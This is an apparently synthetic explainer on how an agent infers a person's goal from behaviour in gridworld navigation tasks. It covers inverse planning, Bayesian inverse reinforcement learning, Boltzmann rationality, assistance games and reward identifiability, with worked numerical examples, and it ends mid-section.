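# Inferring an intended objective from interaction in simple simulated navigation tasks

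## What is the agent trying to infer, and what does a test look like?

Objective inference is the problem of working out what a person wants from what they do and say. It arises in artificial intelligence whenever a system has to act for someone who has not fully specified the task. Much of the basic research uses gridworlds, which are simulated maps of square cells on which a figure moves one cell at a time. A person, or a program standing in for one, has a goal on the map, and an artificial system has to infer that goal in order to help. Economists call a person who delegates a task the *principal* and whoever carries it out the *agent*. Here, the principal is the person or stand-in program, and the agent is the system.

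Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, built a clear example on a map 17 cells wide and nine high. Three cells are marked A, B and C. A is in the upper right corner, B is in the lower right, and C's position changes between versions. A wall extends up from the bottom edge, and a dot has to get past it to reach either corner. The dot, in the role of the principal, sets off for one of the letters. The animation stops partway, and a viewer, in the role of the agent, rates how likely each letter is to be the destination.

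If the wall is solid, a dot that goes round the end of it is on roughly the shortest route to both corners, and viewers rated A and B about equally likely until the dot turned towards one of them. In other versions, the wall has a gap that would shorten the route to B. A dot that still goes round the end is probably not heading for B, and viewers rated B less likely. The dot moves the same way with or without the gap, so the ratings changed because of the shortcut it didn't take.

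A *state* is everything about the world that affects what happens next, which on this map means the positions of the dot, the walls and the letters. An *action* is a move the dot can make: a step to any of the eight neighbouring cells, or staying put. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that someone passes through. A *reward function* gives each state or action a number for how good it is for the principal. Baker and colleagues subtract 1 for a straight step or a pause and √2 for a diagonal step until the dot arrives, so the best plan is the shortest route. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives 50 points for entering the goal cell and subtracts 1 at every time step, so a principal who gets there in eight steps scores 42 and one who takes twelve scores 38. Together, the states, the actions, the reward function and the rules for how actions change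 the state form what computer scientists call a *Markov decision process*.

The agent knows all of this except the reward function. Instead, it has a set of *candidate objectives* and a *belief*, which is a probability for each candidate. With three letters and no movement, the belief might give each letter a probability of one third. After the dot goes around a wall with a gap in it, the probability of B drops by an amount that depends on how the agent expects a principal to move under each candidate.

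### Goals and trade-offs

The simplest goal a principal can have is to reach a destination, such as cell A. Most real goals involve a trade-off, such as arriving quickly but keeping out of the mud, so the agent also has to infer how much weight the principal gives each concern.

Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1 and each muddy cell adds a further penalty of *w*. The direct route takes six steps, three of them through mud, so its total penalty is 6 + 3*w*. A dry detour takes ten steps and has a penalty of 10. A principal who minimises the total penalty takes the detour whenever *w* is greater than 4/3. An agent that sees the principal take the detour can infer that the principal dislikes mud, but not whether *w* is 2 or 20. The difference doesn't matter on this map, because both values lead to the detour. If the detour took sixteen steps instead, a principal with *w* = 2 would walk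 through the mud, while one with *w* = 20 would still take the detour. Both routes end at the same cell, so an agent that considered only destinations would learn nothing from the choice.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses a similar grid with a rug in the middle. An objective there is a list of three weights, one for keeping off the rug, one for not getting dirty and one for reaching the goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) lets the weights take any value between −1 and 1, so there are infinitely many candidate objectives. The weights apply to three features of the map in some trials and ten in others. In this test, the agent has to act on what it infers, not just guess the objective. For the first half of the time, the agent watches a simulated principal move north, south, east or west from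 the middle of the map. Then the agent starts from a random cell and tries to collect as much reward as it can under the principal's objective. The researchers repeated this for 500 randomly drawn objectives.

All of these set-ups assume that the principal has a reward function. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being uncertain about which reward function a person has is different from being uncertain whether the person has one. The assumption is true of a simulated principal in a grid, because the experimenter wrote the function. For a human principal it is a hypothesis, and it may be false for people who change their minds or cannot rank their options.

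### Serving an objective without adopting it

Learning what the principal wants does not settle what the agent should do about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a machine that watches someone every morning and infers that the person values coffee highly. If the machine adopted the inferred reward function as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself instead of helping the person get coffee. The researchers therefore give the agent one fixed aim, to maximise the principal's reward, and let it learn what that reward is.

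This makes goal inference on a grid a case of *value alignment*. For these tests, an agent is aligned to the extent that its actions bring about what the principal's objective ranks highly. The economic parallel with an employer and employee is only partial, because an employer worries that the employee has interests of his own. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' account, an artificial agent need not have any, and the problem arises entirely because the principal knows something the agent does not.

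Oddly, their own navigation test cannot show the difference that the coffee example depends on. The principal's reward depends on where the vehicle goes, and in the second half of the test the agent drives the vehicle. An agent that served the principal would therefore take the same route as one that had adopted the inferred function as its own. Their behaviour could differ if the principal and the agent had separate bodies, or if the principal stepped in with a correction. An agent that serves the principal would treat the correction as new evidence about what it is supposed to maximise, while one that had adopted its earlier estimate as its own objective would treat it as an obstacle.

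Other writers use "value alignment" far more broadly. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found the definitions diverse and often shallow. They think the practice of treating alignment as matching objective functions probably goes back to the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They prefer to define alignment as a continuing process between people and machines that includes balancing the conflicting demands of different groups. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, separates three ways alignment can fail: the formal objective can be wrong, the people and the system can lack information about each other, and the people the system affects can want different things. A grid with a single principal leaves out disagreement between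 people, so the agent never has to decide whose objective counts.

### Four kinds of evidence

An agent can learn about an objective from movement it observes, stated instructions or rewards, answers to questions, and the principal's reactions to its actions. Jeon and colleagues work through examples of all four on the grid with the rug.

Movement is the most familiar kind of evidence. If a principal who chooses routes sensibly walks round the rug to the goal, the agent can infer that they value reaching the goal and see no value in crossing the rug. The agent can also learn from movement it didn't see. If a carpet is pristine and a paved path leads to the same place, people have presumably been avoiding the carpet.

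Instructions need interpreting, even though they seem more direct. Jeon and colleagues treat "Avoid the rug" as meaning all the routes that avoid the rug cells. A purely literal agent could obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving, but a principal who wanted it to stay still would have said so. A principal may also write down a reward function. Even then, Jeon and colleagues treat the function as evidence of what the principal intended, because the principal can vouch for it only in the situations used to develop it.

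Questions let the agent choose what to learn about. It might show the principal two routes and ask which is better. If both end at the goal but only one crosses the rug, the agent can learn about the rug from the answer, but not about how much the goal is worth.

The agent can also learn from the principal's reactions. The principal may push it onto another course, praise or scold it, or switch it off. Because the principal could have let the agent continue, switching it off reveals a preference for the agent stopping where it was over following the rest of its planned route. Praise and blame are hard to interpret because people base them on how the agent did compared with what they expected.

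Jeon and colleagues' main idea is that all of these are choices. The principal picks one option from a set, usually a good one, and the agent works out which routes each option stands for. The agent can then update a single belief about the objective after a walk, a sentence and a press of the off switch in turn. But it often has to guess what the other options were, and a wrong guess can lead it to infer the wrong objective.

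### From inverse reinforcement learning to assistance games

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well under a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning takes observed behaviour, assumes it is optimal, and searches for the reward function. Ng and Russell found that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a difficulty that remains today. They chose among these functions by a rule of thumb, preferring one under which the observed behaviour stood out most clearly from the alternatives.

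Four years later, Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the reward as a weighted sum of known features. They had in mind tasks like driving, where an expert balances several considerations but would struggle to write down how. The weights on mud and rugs follow this approach. Ramachandran and Amir in 2007, and Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, then replaced the perfect expert with one who usually chooses well but sometimes makes mistakes.

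Baker and colleagues came to the same mathematics from psychology. Earlier experiments had shown that infants between six and twelve months old expect a moving shape to take an efficient path to its goal. Baker and colleagues proposed that adults infer goals by *inverse planning*, working out which goal would have led a rational planner to make the movements they saw. The predictions of their best model, which allowed the dot's goal to change along the way, correlated at 0.97 with the average ratings of 16 viewers. But a crude rule, that the dot is heading for whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96, so the correlation alone is not decisive. The two differed mainly on a small group of trials where the dot's latest step was ambiguous but its whole path was not.

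In all this work the observer only watches. Fern and colleagues (2014) had a machine help a person with a hidden goal, but they modelled the person as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the person as a player. In this setup, now called an *assistance game*, the principal and agent both act and both receive the principal's reward, but only the principal knows what that reward is, so the principal has a reason to teach the agent. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) still poses the problem this way and reports that exact solutions remain computationally intractable except in special cases. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) drops the fixed list of candidate goals. Its agent proposes and ranks possible goals in plain language during a conversation, since people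 often revise what they want as they talk.

### Why researchers use small grids

Leike and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, the true objective exists only implicitly, in the behaviour a designer hopes to see, and even the designer can't access it as a function. On a grid, the experimenter writes that function, hides it from the agent, and scores the agent against it afterwards. Because grids allow this kind of scoring, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted Leike and colleagues' grids for language models in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*.

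Small maps also make planning fast. A 17-by-9 map has 153 cells, and for a given layout and goal, a computer can find the best move from every cell almost instantly. The agent needs these plans for each candidate objective to judge which one the principal seems to be following. The experimenter needs the best plan under the true objective to calculate *regret*, the reward lost by acting on the inferred objective instead of the true one.

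Finally, the experimenter can change one thing and keep the rest fixed. Baker and colleagues combined four arrangements of the letters, two kinds of wall and several paths into 36 conditions, which let them attribute the drop in B's rating to the gap. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two styles of demonstration on the same 500 objectives, so neither style could benefit from an easier set. *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025) argues for grids because they are simple enough to investigate in depth and researchers can still build substantial difficulties into them.

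Grid tests are better suited to exposing bad methods than to certifying good ones. Leike and colleagues describe theirs as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that misbehaves on a ten-by-ten map is unlikely to do better in the real world. Passing is much weaker evidence that a method is safe, since the map leaves out so much. Their collection has no test of learning a principal's objective, a problem they thought important but found harder to specify as a grid than the ones they included. This is presumably in part because such a test needs a principal as well as a map, and someone has to decide how that principal behaves.

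## How does an agent work out a goal by watching someone move?

An agent that watches someone cross a map sees only a series of positions. To infer a goal from these, it needs a *principal model*, an assumption about how the person being watched (the principal) would move under each candidate objective. In inverse planning, the agent lists the candidate objectives, computes how good each available action would be under each one, converts those values into probabilities of the principal taking each action, and updates its belief in favour of the candidates under which the observed action was likely.

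### A worked example

Suppose the principal stands at (0,0) on an open grid and can step north, south, east or west. Goal A is at (4,0), and goal B is at (4,4), four cells east and four north. Each step has a penalty of 1, and the agent initially assigns each goal a probability of 0.5.

The value of an action is the total reward the principal would collect by taking it and then following the best route. If the goal is A, a step east leaves three more steps, so its value is −4. A step in any other direction leaves five more, so its value is −6. If the goal is B, east and north each have a value of −8, and south and west each have a value of −10.

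A perfect planner would always take an action with the highest value. The usual principal model allows for mistakes by using the *Boltzmann rule*, under which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value). Only the differences between values matter, so with β = 1 the agent can give the best action a weight of 1 and an action that is worse by 2 a weight of exp(−2), or 0.135. The probability of a first step east is then:

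- under A, 1 / (1 + 3 × 0.135) = 0.71
- under B, 1 / (2 + 2 × 0.135) = 0.44

Finally, the agent applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability of the observed action under that candidate, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After a step east, the belief in A is (0.5 × 0.71) / (0.5 × 0.71 + 0.5 × 0.44) = 0.62. A first step north would lower the belief in A to 0.18, because its probability is only 0.096 under A but 0.44 under B. North is stronger evidence because it is a mistake for someone going to A, whereas east is a sensible start for either goal.

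The principal model treats each step as a separate choice that depends only on the goal and the current cell, so the likelihood ratios from successive steps multiply. Each step east along the bottom row multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.711 / 0.440, or about 1.615. Four steps multiply the odds by 6.8, which gives a belief in A of 6.8 / 7.8 = 0.87. The principal is now standing on A, but B still has a probability of 0.13 because walking east and then north is one of the shortest routes to B.

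### What β changes

The number β expresses how reliably the agent expects the principal to choose well. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) describes it as confidence that the person is acting optimally, on a scale from zero to infinity. Redoing the example with other values of β gives these beliefs in A:

| β | After one step east | After one step north | After four steps east |
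|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| infinite | 0.67 | 0 | 0.94 |

At β = 0 the agent expects random movement and learns nothing. As β rises, each step changes the agent's belief more, including steps taken by mistake. Suppose the principal steps north and then straight back south. With β = 1, the belief in A drops to 0.18 and then recovers to 0.62. With infinite β, the first step is impossible for someone going to A and the second is impossible for someone going to B, so both candidates end up with probability zero and Bayes' rule gives no result.

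β also has no meaning apart from the size of the rewards. Doubling it has the same effect as doubling the cost of every step. And the rule describes only one kind of mistake, a slip that becomes rarer as it becomes more costly, while people also make mistakes that are more systematic.

### From destinations to weights

The same method works when the candidates are reward functions instead of destinations. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir put a prior probability on every possible reward function, used the Boltzmann rule to calculate the probability of the observed actions, and updated the prior by Bayes' rule.

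On the muddy map from the previous section, the direct route costs 6 + 3*w* and the dry detour costs 10. If the principal chooses between them by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the probability of the detour is 1 / (1 + exp(4 − 3*w*)), which is 0.02 for *w* = 0, 0.88 for *w* = 2 and almost exactly 1 for *w* = 20. An agent that began with equal belief in these three values and saw one detour would give them probabilities of 0.01, 0.46 and 0.53. It can nearly rule out that the principal is indifferent to mud, but it still knows very little about how strongly the principal dislikes it.

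More trips would help, but only because the agent expects the principal to make mistakes. A principal with *w* = 2 should walk through the mud about one time in eight, so after twenty detours in a row the agent favours *w* = 20 by about 13 to 1. An agent that assumed perfect choices would expect both principals to detour every time, so it could never tell them apart. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern on their navigation grid, with a simulated principal who chose informative routes. Regret was lowest when the agent assumed an intermediate level of rationality. When it assumed too little, it learned nothing from the route, and when it assumed too much, it predicted the same route for many objectives.

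The prior matters more here than with two destinations. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a flat prior when nothing is known, one concentrated near zero when most places are probably worth nothing, and one with peaks at both extremes when a few cells are goals and the rest are not. With a continuous range of weights there is usually no formula for the updated belief, so they drew a large sample of reward functions from it. They tested the method on random problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, using simulated experts who were good but imperfect. It recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's original algorithm, and the behaviour based on them lost less reward. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also use the Boltzmann rule and present methods meant to approximate the belief better.

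### Scoring whole trajectories

The mud calculation compared two complete routes, while the example with A and B scored one step at a time. These two approaches can give different results. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe three equally good routes between two places. One separates from the others at the first junction, and the other two share a road before they split. Scoring step by step gives the separate route a probability of one half and the others a quarter each, only because of where the junctions are. The probabilities are different for the return trip.

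Their alternative gives each whole trajectory a probability proportional to exp(reward), where the reward is a weighted sum of the trajectory's features, such as the number of muddy cells or left turns. All three routes then have a probability of one third.

The difference also affects the A and B example. Suppose the principal takes only shortest routes. Only one of the 70 shortest routes to B begins with four steps east. If the principal is equally likely to choose any route, those four steps have a probability of 1/70 if the goal is B, and the agent's belief in A rises to 0.99. If the principal chooses evenly at each cell between the steps that lie on a shortest route, the probability is 1/16 and the belief is 0.94. The right assumption depends on whether people choose a route in advance or decide at each cell.

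The name "maximum entropy" comes from how Ziebart and colleagues derive the formula. Many probability distributions over trajectories would reproduce the average features of the observed ones. They choose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the averages. The algorithm fits the weights by repeated correction. If the principal crosses one muddy cell per trip on average and the current weights predict three, the algorithm raises the penalty for mud and tries again. This produces a single best set of weights, whereas Ramachandran and Amir's method produces a probability distribution over all possible sets.

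Ziebart and colleagues tested their version on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using a map of more than 300,000 road segments. Given the start and end of a trip it had not seen, the method predicted a route that matched the driver's for 78.8% of the distance on average. The step-by-step model's routes matched for 77.3%, and the fastest route matched for 72.4%. Learning the drivers' preferences therefore improved predictions much more than choosing between the two scoring methods did.

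### Acting on the average

Ramachandran and Amir proved that an agent that will get no more evidence does better to act on the mean reward function than on the most probable one. The mean is the average of all the candidates, weighted by the agent's belief in each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extended the result to the second half of their game, where the agent acts alone.

Suppose the agent gives *w* = 2 a probability of 0.6 and *w* = 20 a probability of 0.4, and the dry detour now takes sixteen steps. If the agent planned with the more probable value, it would walk through the mud, for a total penalty of 12. But that route's penalty is 66 if *w* is 20, so its expected penalty is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 66 = 33.6. The detour's penalty is 16 whatever *w* is. An agent that plans with the mean of *w*, 9.2, gets 6 + 3 × 9.2 = 33.6 for the muddy route and correctly takes the detour.

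The two calculations agree because the total penalty for a fixed route is a sum that includes *w* once for each muddy cell. Averaging the total over the belief therefore gives the same answer as averaging *w* first. The proof extends this to every plan. A plan's expected value is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by the time the plan is expected to spend there, with later visits counting for less. The plan with the best average score is therefore the best plan for the average reward function.

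Averaging rewards differs from averaging destinations. If reaching the goal is worth 50 and the agent assigns probability 0.87 to A being the goal, the mean reward function gives 43.5 at A, 6.5 at B, and nothing halfway between them.

The result depends on the agent caring only about expected reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also considers a more cautious criterion that prioritizes the worst outcomes. The mean can also depend heavily on the prior. One detour puts no upper limit on *w*, so a uniform prior up to 200 instead of 20 makes the mean roughly ten times as high. If the principal can still answer a question or step in, the agent needs to consider its uncertainty as well as the mean to judge how much it would gain by waiting.

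### How closely does this match human judgement?

Baker and colleagues built their model of human goal inference from the same parts, the Boltzmann rule and Bayes' rule, but varied the assumption about goals. One version gave the dot a single fixed destination. Another let the destination change after any step with probability γ, so the agent's belief moves partway back to the prior before each update. At γ = 1 the belief returns fully to the prior and only the latest step counts, which is the crude rule that did nearly as well in their first experiment. A third version allowed for a stop on the way to the final goal.

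They told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens. The first experiment was the rating task described earlier. In the second, another 16 people watched longer stretches of the same paths and judged what the alien had had in mind at an earlier, marked point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete trips and then judged whether the same alien, starting from somewhere new, would go straight to its goal or pass through a particular cell on the way. The correlations between each version and the average human rating were:

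| Assumption about the goal | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Fixed goal, possible stop | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only the latest step counts | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

A model that assumes one fixed goal failed because it has to give the same answer for every point on a completed path, but people's answers changed along the way. In the third experiment, it always predicted the shortest route, while people who had seen several trips detour through the same cell expected the next trip to do so too.

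In the first experiment, the best-fitting β was 2.0 when the model allowed the alien's goal to change, but only 0.5 when the goal was fixed, because carelessness was then the only explanation for a detour. An agent with too narrow a list of goals could likewise mistake purposeful behaviour for noise.

No single assumption matched people's judgements best in all three experiments, so the researchers might always have been able to find one that fitted. They guarded against the simpler version of this problem by testing each model on data held out from the fitting. They also checked, without using the ratings, which assumption made each experiment's animations most probable. In every experiment, it was the same assumption that best matched people's judgements. However, the correlations measure agreement with human observers, who can also be wrong about a goal.

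### Principals who plan badly

A principal who follows the Boltzmann rule knows the exact value of every action but occasionally fails to take the best one. Real mistakes often happen earlier, during planning. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied these planning mistakes in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, using a grid called Doors, Keys and Gems. The principal wants one of three coloured gems, some of which are behind locked doors. Each key works only once, so a principal who uses a key on the wrong door may never be able to reach the desired gem.

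The model treats the principal as a planner that searches ahead through a random number of states, favouring those that look close to the goal. The planner carries out the partial plan it has found, then searches again when that plan runs out. Because it can stop searching before it finds that a second key is needed, the model can produce detours, backtracking and failure. An agent using the model can therefore infer that the principal wanted the blue gem even when the principal has just made that gem unreachable.

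The agent inverts this model using a set of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. When the principal moves, the agent extends any plan that has run out and gives more weight to guesses that predicted the move. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it drops the weak ones and can bring back goals that it abandoned too early. The method is *online*, meaning the agent updates its belief after each move.

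Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the planner model against a Boltzmann method on ten trajectories, six of which involved inefficient or failed plans, and compared both with the judgements of eight people. The standard Boltzmann method could not finish its calculations on this grid, so they used a strengthened version that was given in advance the states the principal would visit and could concentrate its computation on them. The planner model's inferences correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann method. In one case, the principal picked up a key and then turned back for another. The inferences of both people and the planner model shifted from the yellow gem to the blue one, but the Boltzmann method still favoured the yellow gem because it treated turning back as another slip.

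The two methods were more evenly matched at identifying the true goal. A quarter of the way along the trajectories, the planner model ranked the right gem first 74% of the time, compared with 44% for the strengthened Boltzmann method. By the three-quarter point, the Boltzmann method was slightly ahead, at 80% to 74%. Each method had an unfair advantage. The Boltzmann method had advance knowledge, and the planner model was tested on imperfect trajectories that the researchers had generated with that same model and the same settings. On routes made by five human players, the planner model ranked the right gem first 79% of the time at the three-quarter point, so it also works on mistakes it did not generate.

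Researchers still use the grid. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) tested irreversible mistakes on more people, with a planner that ignores doors when measuring distance through the maze. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) changed the rules, for example by letting a key open every door of its colour, and had a language model write the description of the world from the instructions. Their system then infers goals with an extended version of the 2020 algorithm, but returns to the Boltzmann rule for choosing actions.

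### One planning problem for each candidate

On an open grid, the agent can find the value of an action by counting cells, but when there are walls, doors and mud, it has to plan. A standard method is *value iteration*, which starts with a rough value for every state and repeatedly recalculates each one from its neighbours until the values settle. The result is valid for only one reward function, so the agent has to repeat the calculation for every candidate.

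Doors, Keys and Gems has only three goals but about 100,000 states, because each state includes which keys the principal holds and which doors are open. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' standard Boltzmann method took an average of 55 minutes to prepare, but its values still had not settled and it did no better than guessing. The planner model needed about three seconds, because it plans only as far as the principal has gone and so visited only about 2,100 states. Full planning is the better choice, however, when the map is small enough. On a taxi grid with 125 states, the standard method was quicker overall and, by the three-quarter point, more accurate (92% to 67%).

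Each weight added to the reward function multiplies the number of candidate reward functions but leaves the number of states unchanged. With ten possible values per weight, three weights give 1,000 planning problems and ten weights give ten billion. Sampling avoids listing them all, but the agent still needs a plan for each reward function it samples. Ramachandran and Amir reduce this work by moving in small steps between neighbouring reward functions. The best plan usually changes little at each step, so the agent can repair the old one. Even so, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* observed in 2019 that researchers typically used such methods only with a small number of hand-made features.

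Current systems limit the computation in different ways. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) keeps the list of candidates short enough to check every combination of goal and belief about the world in advance. Other researchers train a neural network to replace the planner. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, work with a physical robot arm, where testing one candidate can require planning a long sequence of grasps, placements and collision-free paths. They have a vision-language model propose a limited number of candidates, each a short program describing what the person was trying to do. They then score the candidates with a faster approximation to the full calculation.

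## What happens when two candidate goals fit the same behaviour?

If two candidate objectives give the same probabilities to the movements an agent observes, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged, however long the agent watches. An objective is *identifiable* from a kind of evidence if enough of that evidence would distinguish it from every alternative. Optimal behaviour rarely identifies a reward function, so Ng and Russell and many later researchers added a rule for choosing among the functions that fit.

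### Three sources of ambiguity

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the causes of unidentifiability, where more than one goal fits the same behaviour, to see which of them an agent could remove.

One cause of this ambiguity is that a constant reward function fits any behaviour. If every cell is worth the same, no route is better than any other, so whatever the principal does is optimal. An indifferent principal might happen to walk exactly like one who wants to reach cell A. Amin and Singh don't require an algorithm to recognise the indifferent principal, because an algorithm that did would sometimes misjudge the one who wants to reach A. This problem arises only when the model assumes a perfect planner. Under the Boltzmann rule, an indifferent principal moves at random, so a steady walk towards A is evidence against indifference.

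Two reward functions can also represent the same goal with different numbers. Suppose four cells are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and a principal with either set of numbers would behave the same way on any map. Amin and Singh compare this to counting money in dollars or cents. They prove that two reward functions produce the same behaviour on every map only if they become identical when each is shifted and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The proof assumes that the principal collects reward indefinitely. In a task that ends on arrival, adding 2 to a reward of -1 per step would turn every step into a gain and give the principal a reason to delay arriving.

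The third cause is a real difference in what the principal wants that the observed behaviour doesn't reveal. On one of Amin and Singh's grids, the principal always takes a shortest route to a cell marked x. Perhaps only x has any value, or perhaps another cell, y, has a little too, and the principal passes through it whenever a shortest route to x allows. Both explanations fit every move, but moving the walls makes it possible to tell them apart. In one new layout, the principal's route shows that y has some value. In another, the principal goes to y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven, so the agent learns something about their relative value.

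### Choosing maps that separate the candidates

Amin and Singh prove that an agent can remove this third kind of ambiguity completely if it can choose the rules of movement. The number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of cells divided by the permitted error.

The agent first pairs up the cells and, in each pair, lets the principal choose between staying put and moving to the other cell. Half the cells drop out in each round. With 100 cells, the agent finds the best one after seven rounds and the worst after at most seven more. Then, in each cell other than these two, the principal chooses between staying there for good and taking a lottery that leads to either the best cell or the worst. If the principal turns down a 50% chance of the best cell, the current cell is worth at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent next offers a 75% chance, and so on,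 halving the range each time. It can do this for every cell at once, so seven more rounds bring all the values to within 0.01. The whole method takes about 21 environments.

The conditions are demanding. The principal has to act optimally in every environment, and the agent has to see what the principal would do from every cell, not just those along one path. The reward has to depend only on the cell, differ between at least some cells, and stay the same when the rules change. The agent also has to be able to impose any rules, including ones that send the principal at random to one end of the map or the other. Amin and Singh consider this ability unrealistic, so they also tested an agent that could only build walls.

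The test used a ten-by-ten grid with one cell worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and selection rule tested left an error of more than 5 in the worst-estimated cell. The agent did much better when it watched the principal in a series of mazes and chose each maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. After 25 mazes, the largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that drew mazes at random. With chosen mazes, the error had fallen to 0.97 by the sixteenth. Random mazes seemed to stop helping after a while, perhaps because the principal kept facing choices it had already made.

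### What each kind of data leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much an agent could learn from an unlimited supply of each kind of evidence. Their central result is that each kind determines the reward function only up to a particular set of transformations. Applying one of these transformations to the true reward function produces another that fits the data equally well, so more data of the same kind will never exclude it.

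One of these transformations is *potential shaping*, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. It gives every cell a number, called its potential. Each move then earns its original reward, plus the potential of the new cell, minus the potential of the old one. (If later rewards count for less, the new cell's potential is discounted too.)

Suppose a principal can reach the goal in two steps by crossing one muddy cell. Stepping into the mud has a penalty of 3 and stepping out onto the goal has a penalty of 1, totalling 4. Now give the mud a potential of 5 and every other cell 0, and add the change in potential to the reward for each step. Stepping into the mud earns −3 + 5 = 2, and stepping out earns −1 − 5 = −6. The total is still −4. The totals for routes that avoid the mud don't change either, so the principal's best route is the same under both reward functions. Yet someone who read the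 second function cell by cell would conclude that the principal likes stepping in mud.

The same cancellation happens on every route, because each potential is added on the way into a cell and subtracted on the way out. This leaves only the difference between the potentials of the first and last cells. Amin and Singh didn't have to deal with potential shaping because they assumed that reward depends only on the cell the principal reaches. Skalse and colleagues also let reward depend on the previous cell and the action.

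Here is what unlimited evidence from a single map leaves undetermined:

| Evidence | What the agent still can't determine |
|---|---|
| A perfect planner's best actions in every state | Any change to the rewards that leaves the same actions best |
| A Boltzmann-rational principal's choices in every state | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its possible results |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and the rewards of moves nobody can reach |
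| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | The rewards of impossible moves |
| Error-free comparisons of the same fragments | The rewards of impossible moves, and at least the overall scale |

An agent can learn more from comparisons that contain mistakes than from perfect ones. If the principal picks the worse of two routes 40% of the time, the routes must be close in value, while a principal who never errs reveals only which route is better. In the previous section, repeated detours separated a mild dislike of mud from a strong one in the same way. The benefit depends on the agent modelling the principal's mistakes correctly.

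Combining two kinds of evidence helps when each can distinguish between goals that the other can't. But Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds leave similar ambiguities on a fixed map, so an agent may learn more by observing the principal on several maps than by combining kinds of evidence on one. This agrees with Amin and Singh's results.

### When the leftover ambiguity matters

Ambiguity does no harm if the same behaviour is best under every remaining candidate. An agent that learns and acts on the same map can usually find the best plan even if it can't identify the reward function. Skalse and colleagues note an exception when the agent learns from error-free comparisons and actions have uncertain results. The agent can learn that the principal prefers a dry path to a muddy one, and a muddy one to standing still, but not whether they would give up the muddy path and risk standing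 still for a chance of the dry one.

Potential shaping preserves the best behaviour under any rules of movement, so it remains harmless when the map changes. The function that seems to reward stepping in mud would still lead an agent along the right routes in a new maze.

Two candidate goals can fit the same behaviour when they divide an action's reward differently among its possible results but give the action the same average reward. Suppose a step east lands on the path 80% of the time and slides into mud the other 20%. One candidate gives 0 for the path and −5 for the mud, and another gives −2 for the path and +3 for the mud. Both average −1, so the principal's choices on this map can't separate them. On an icier map, where the step ends in mud half the time, the averages are −2.5 and +0.5, so the step is a loss under the first candidate and a gain under the second.

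Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Some actions may have results with different probabilities on the new map than on the old one. For any choice of expected rewards for those actions, some reward function produces them and still fits all the data from the old map. Even a small change in the rules can therefore leave the agent with no guarantee about the actions the change affects. The proof needs rewards that depend on where an action leads. If rewards depend only on the current cell and the action, this particular ambiguity does not arise.

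Other ambiguities can still cause trouble on a new map, as the unknown mud penalty did once the dry detour became longer.

### Values that rise and fall together

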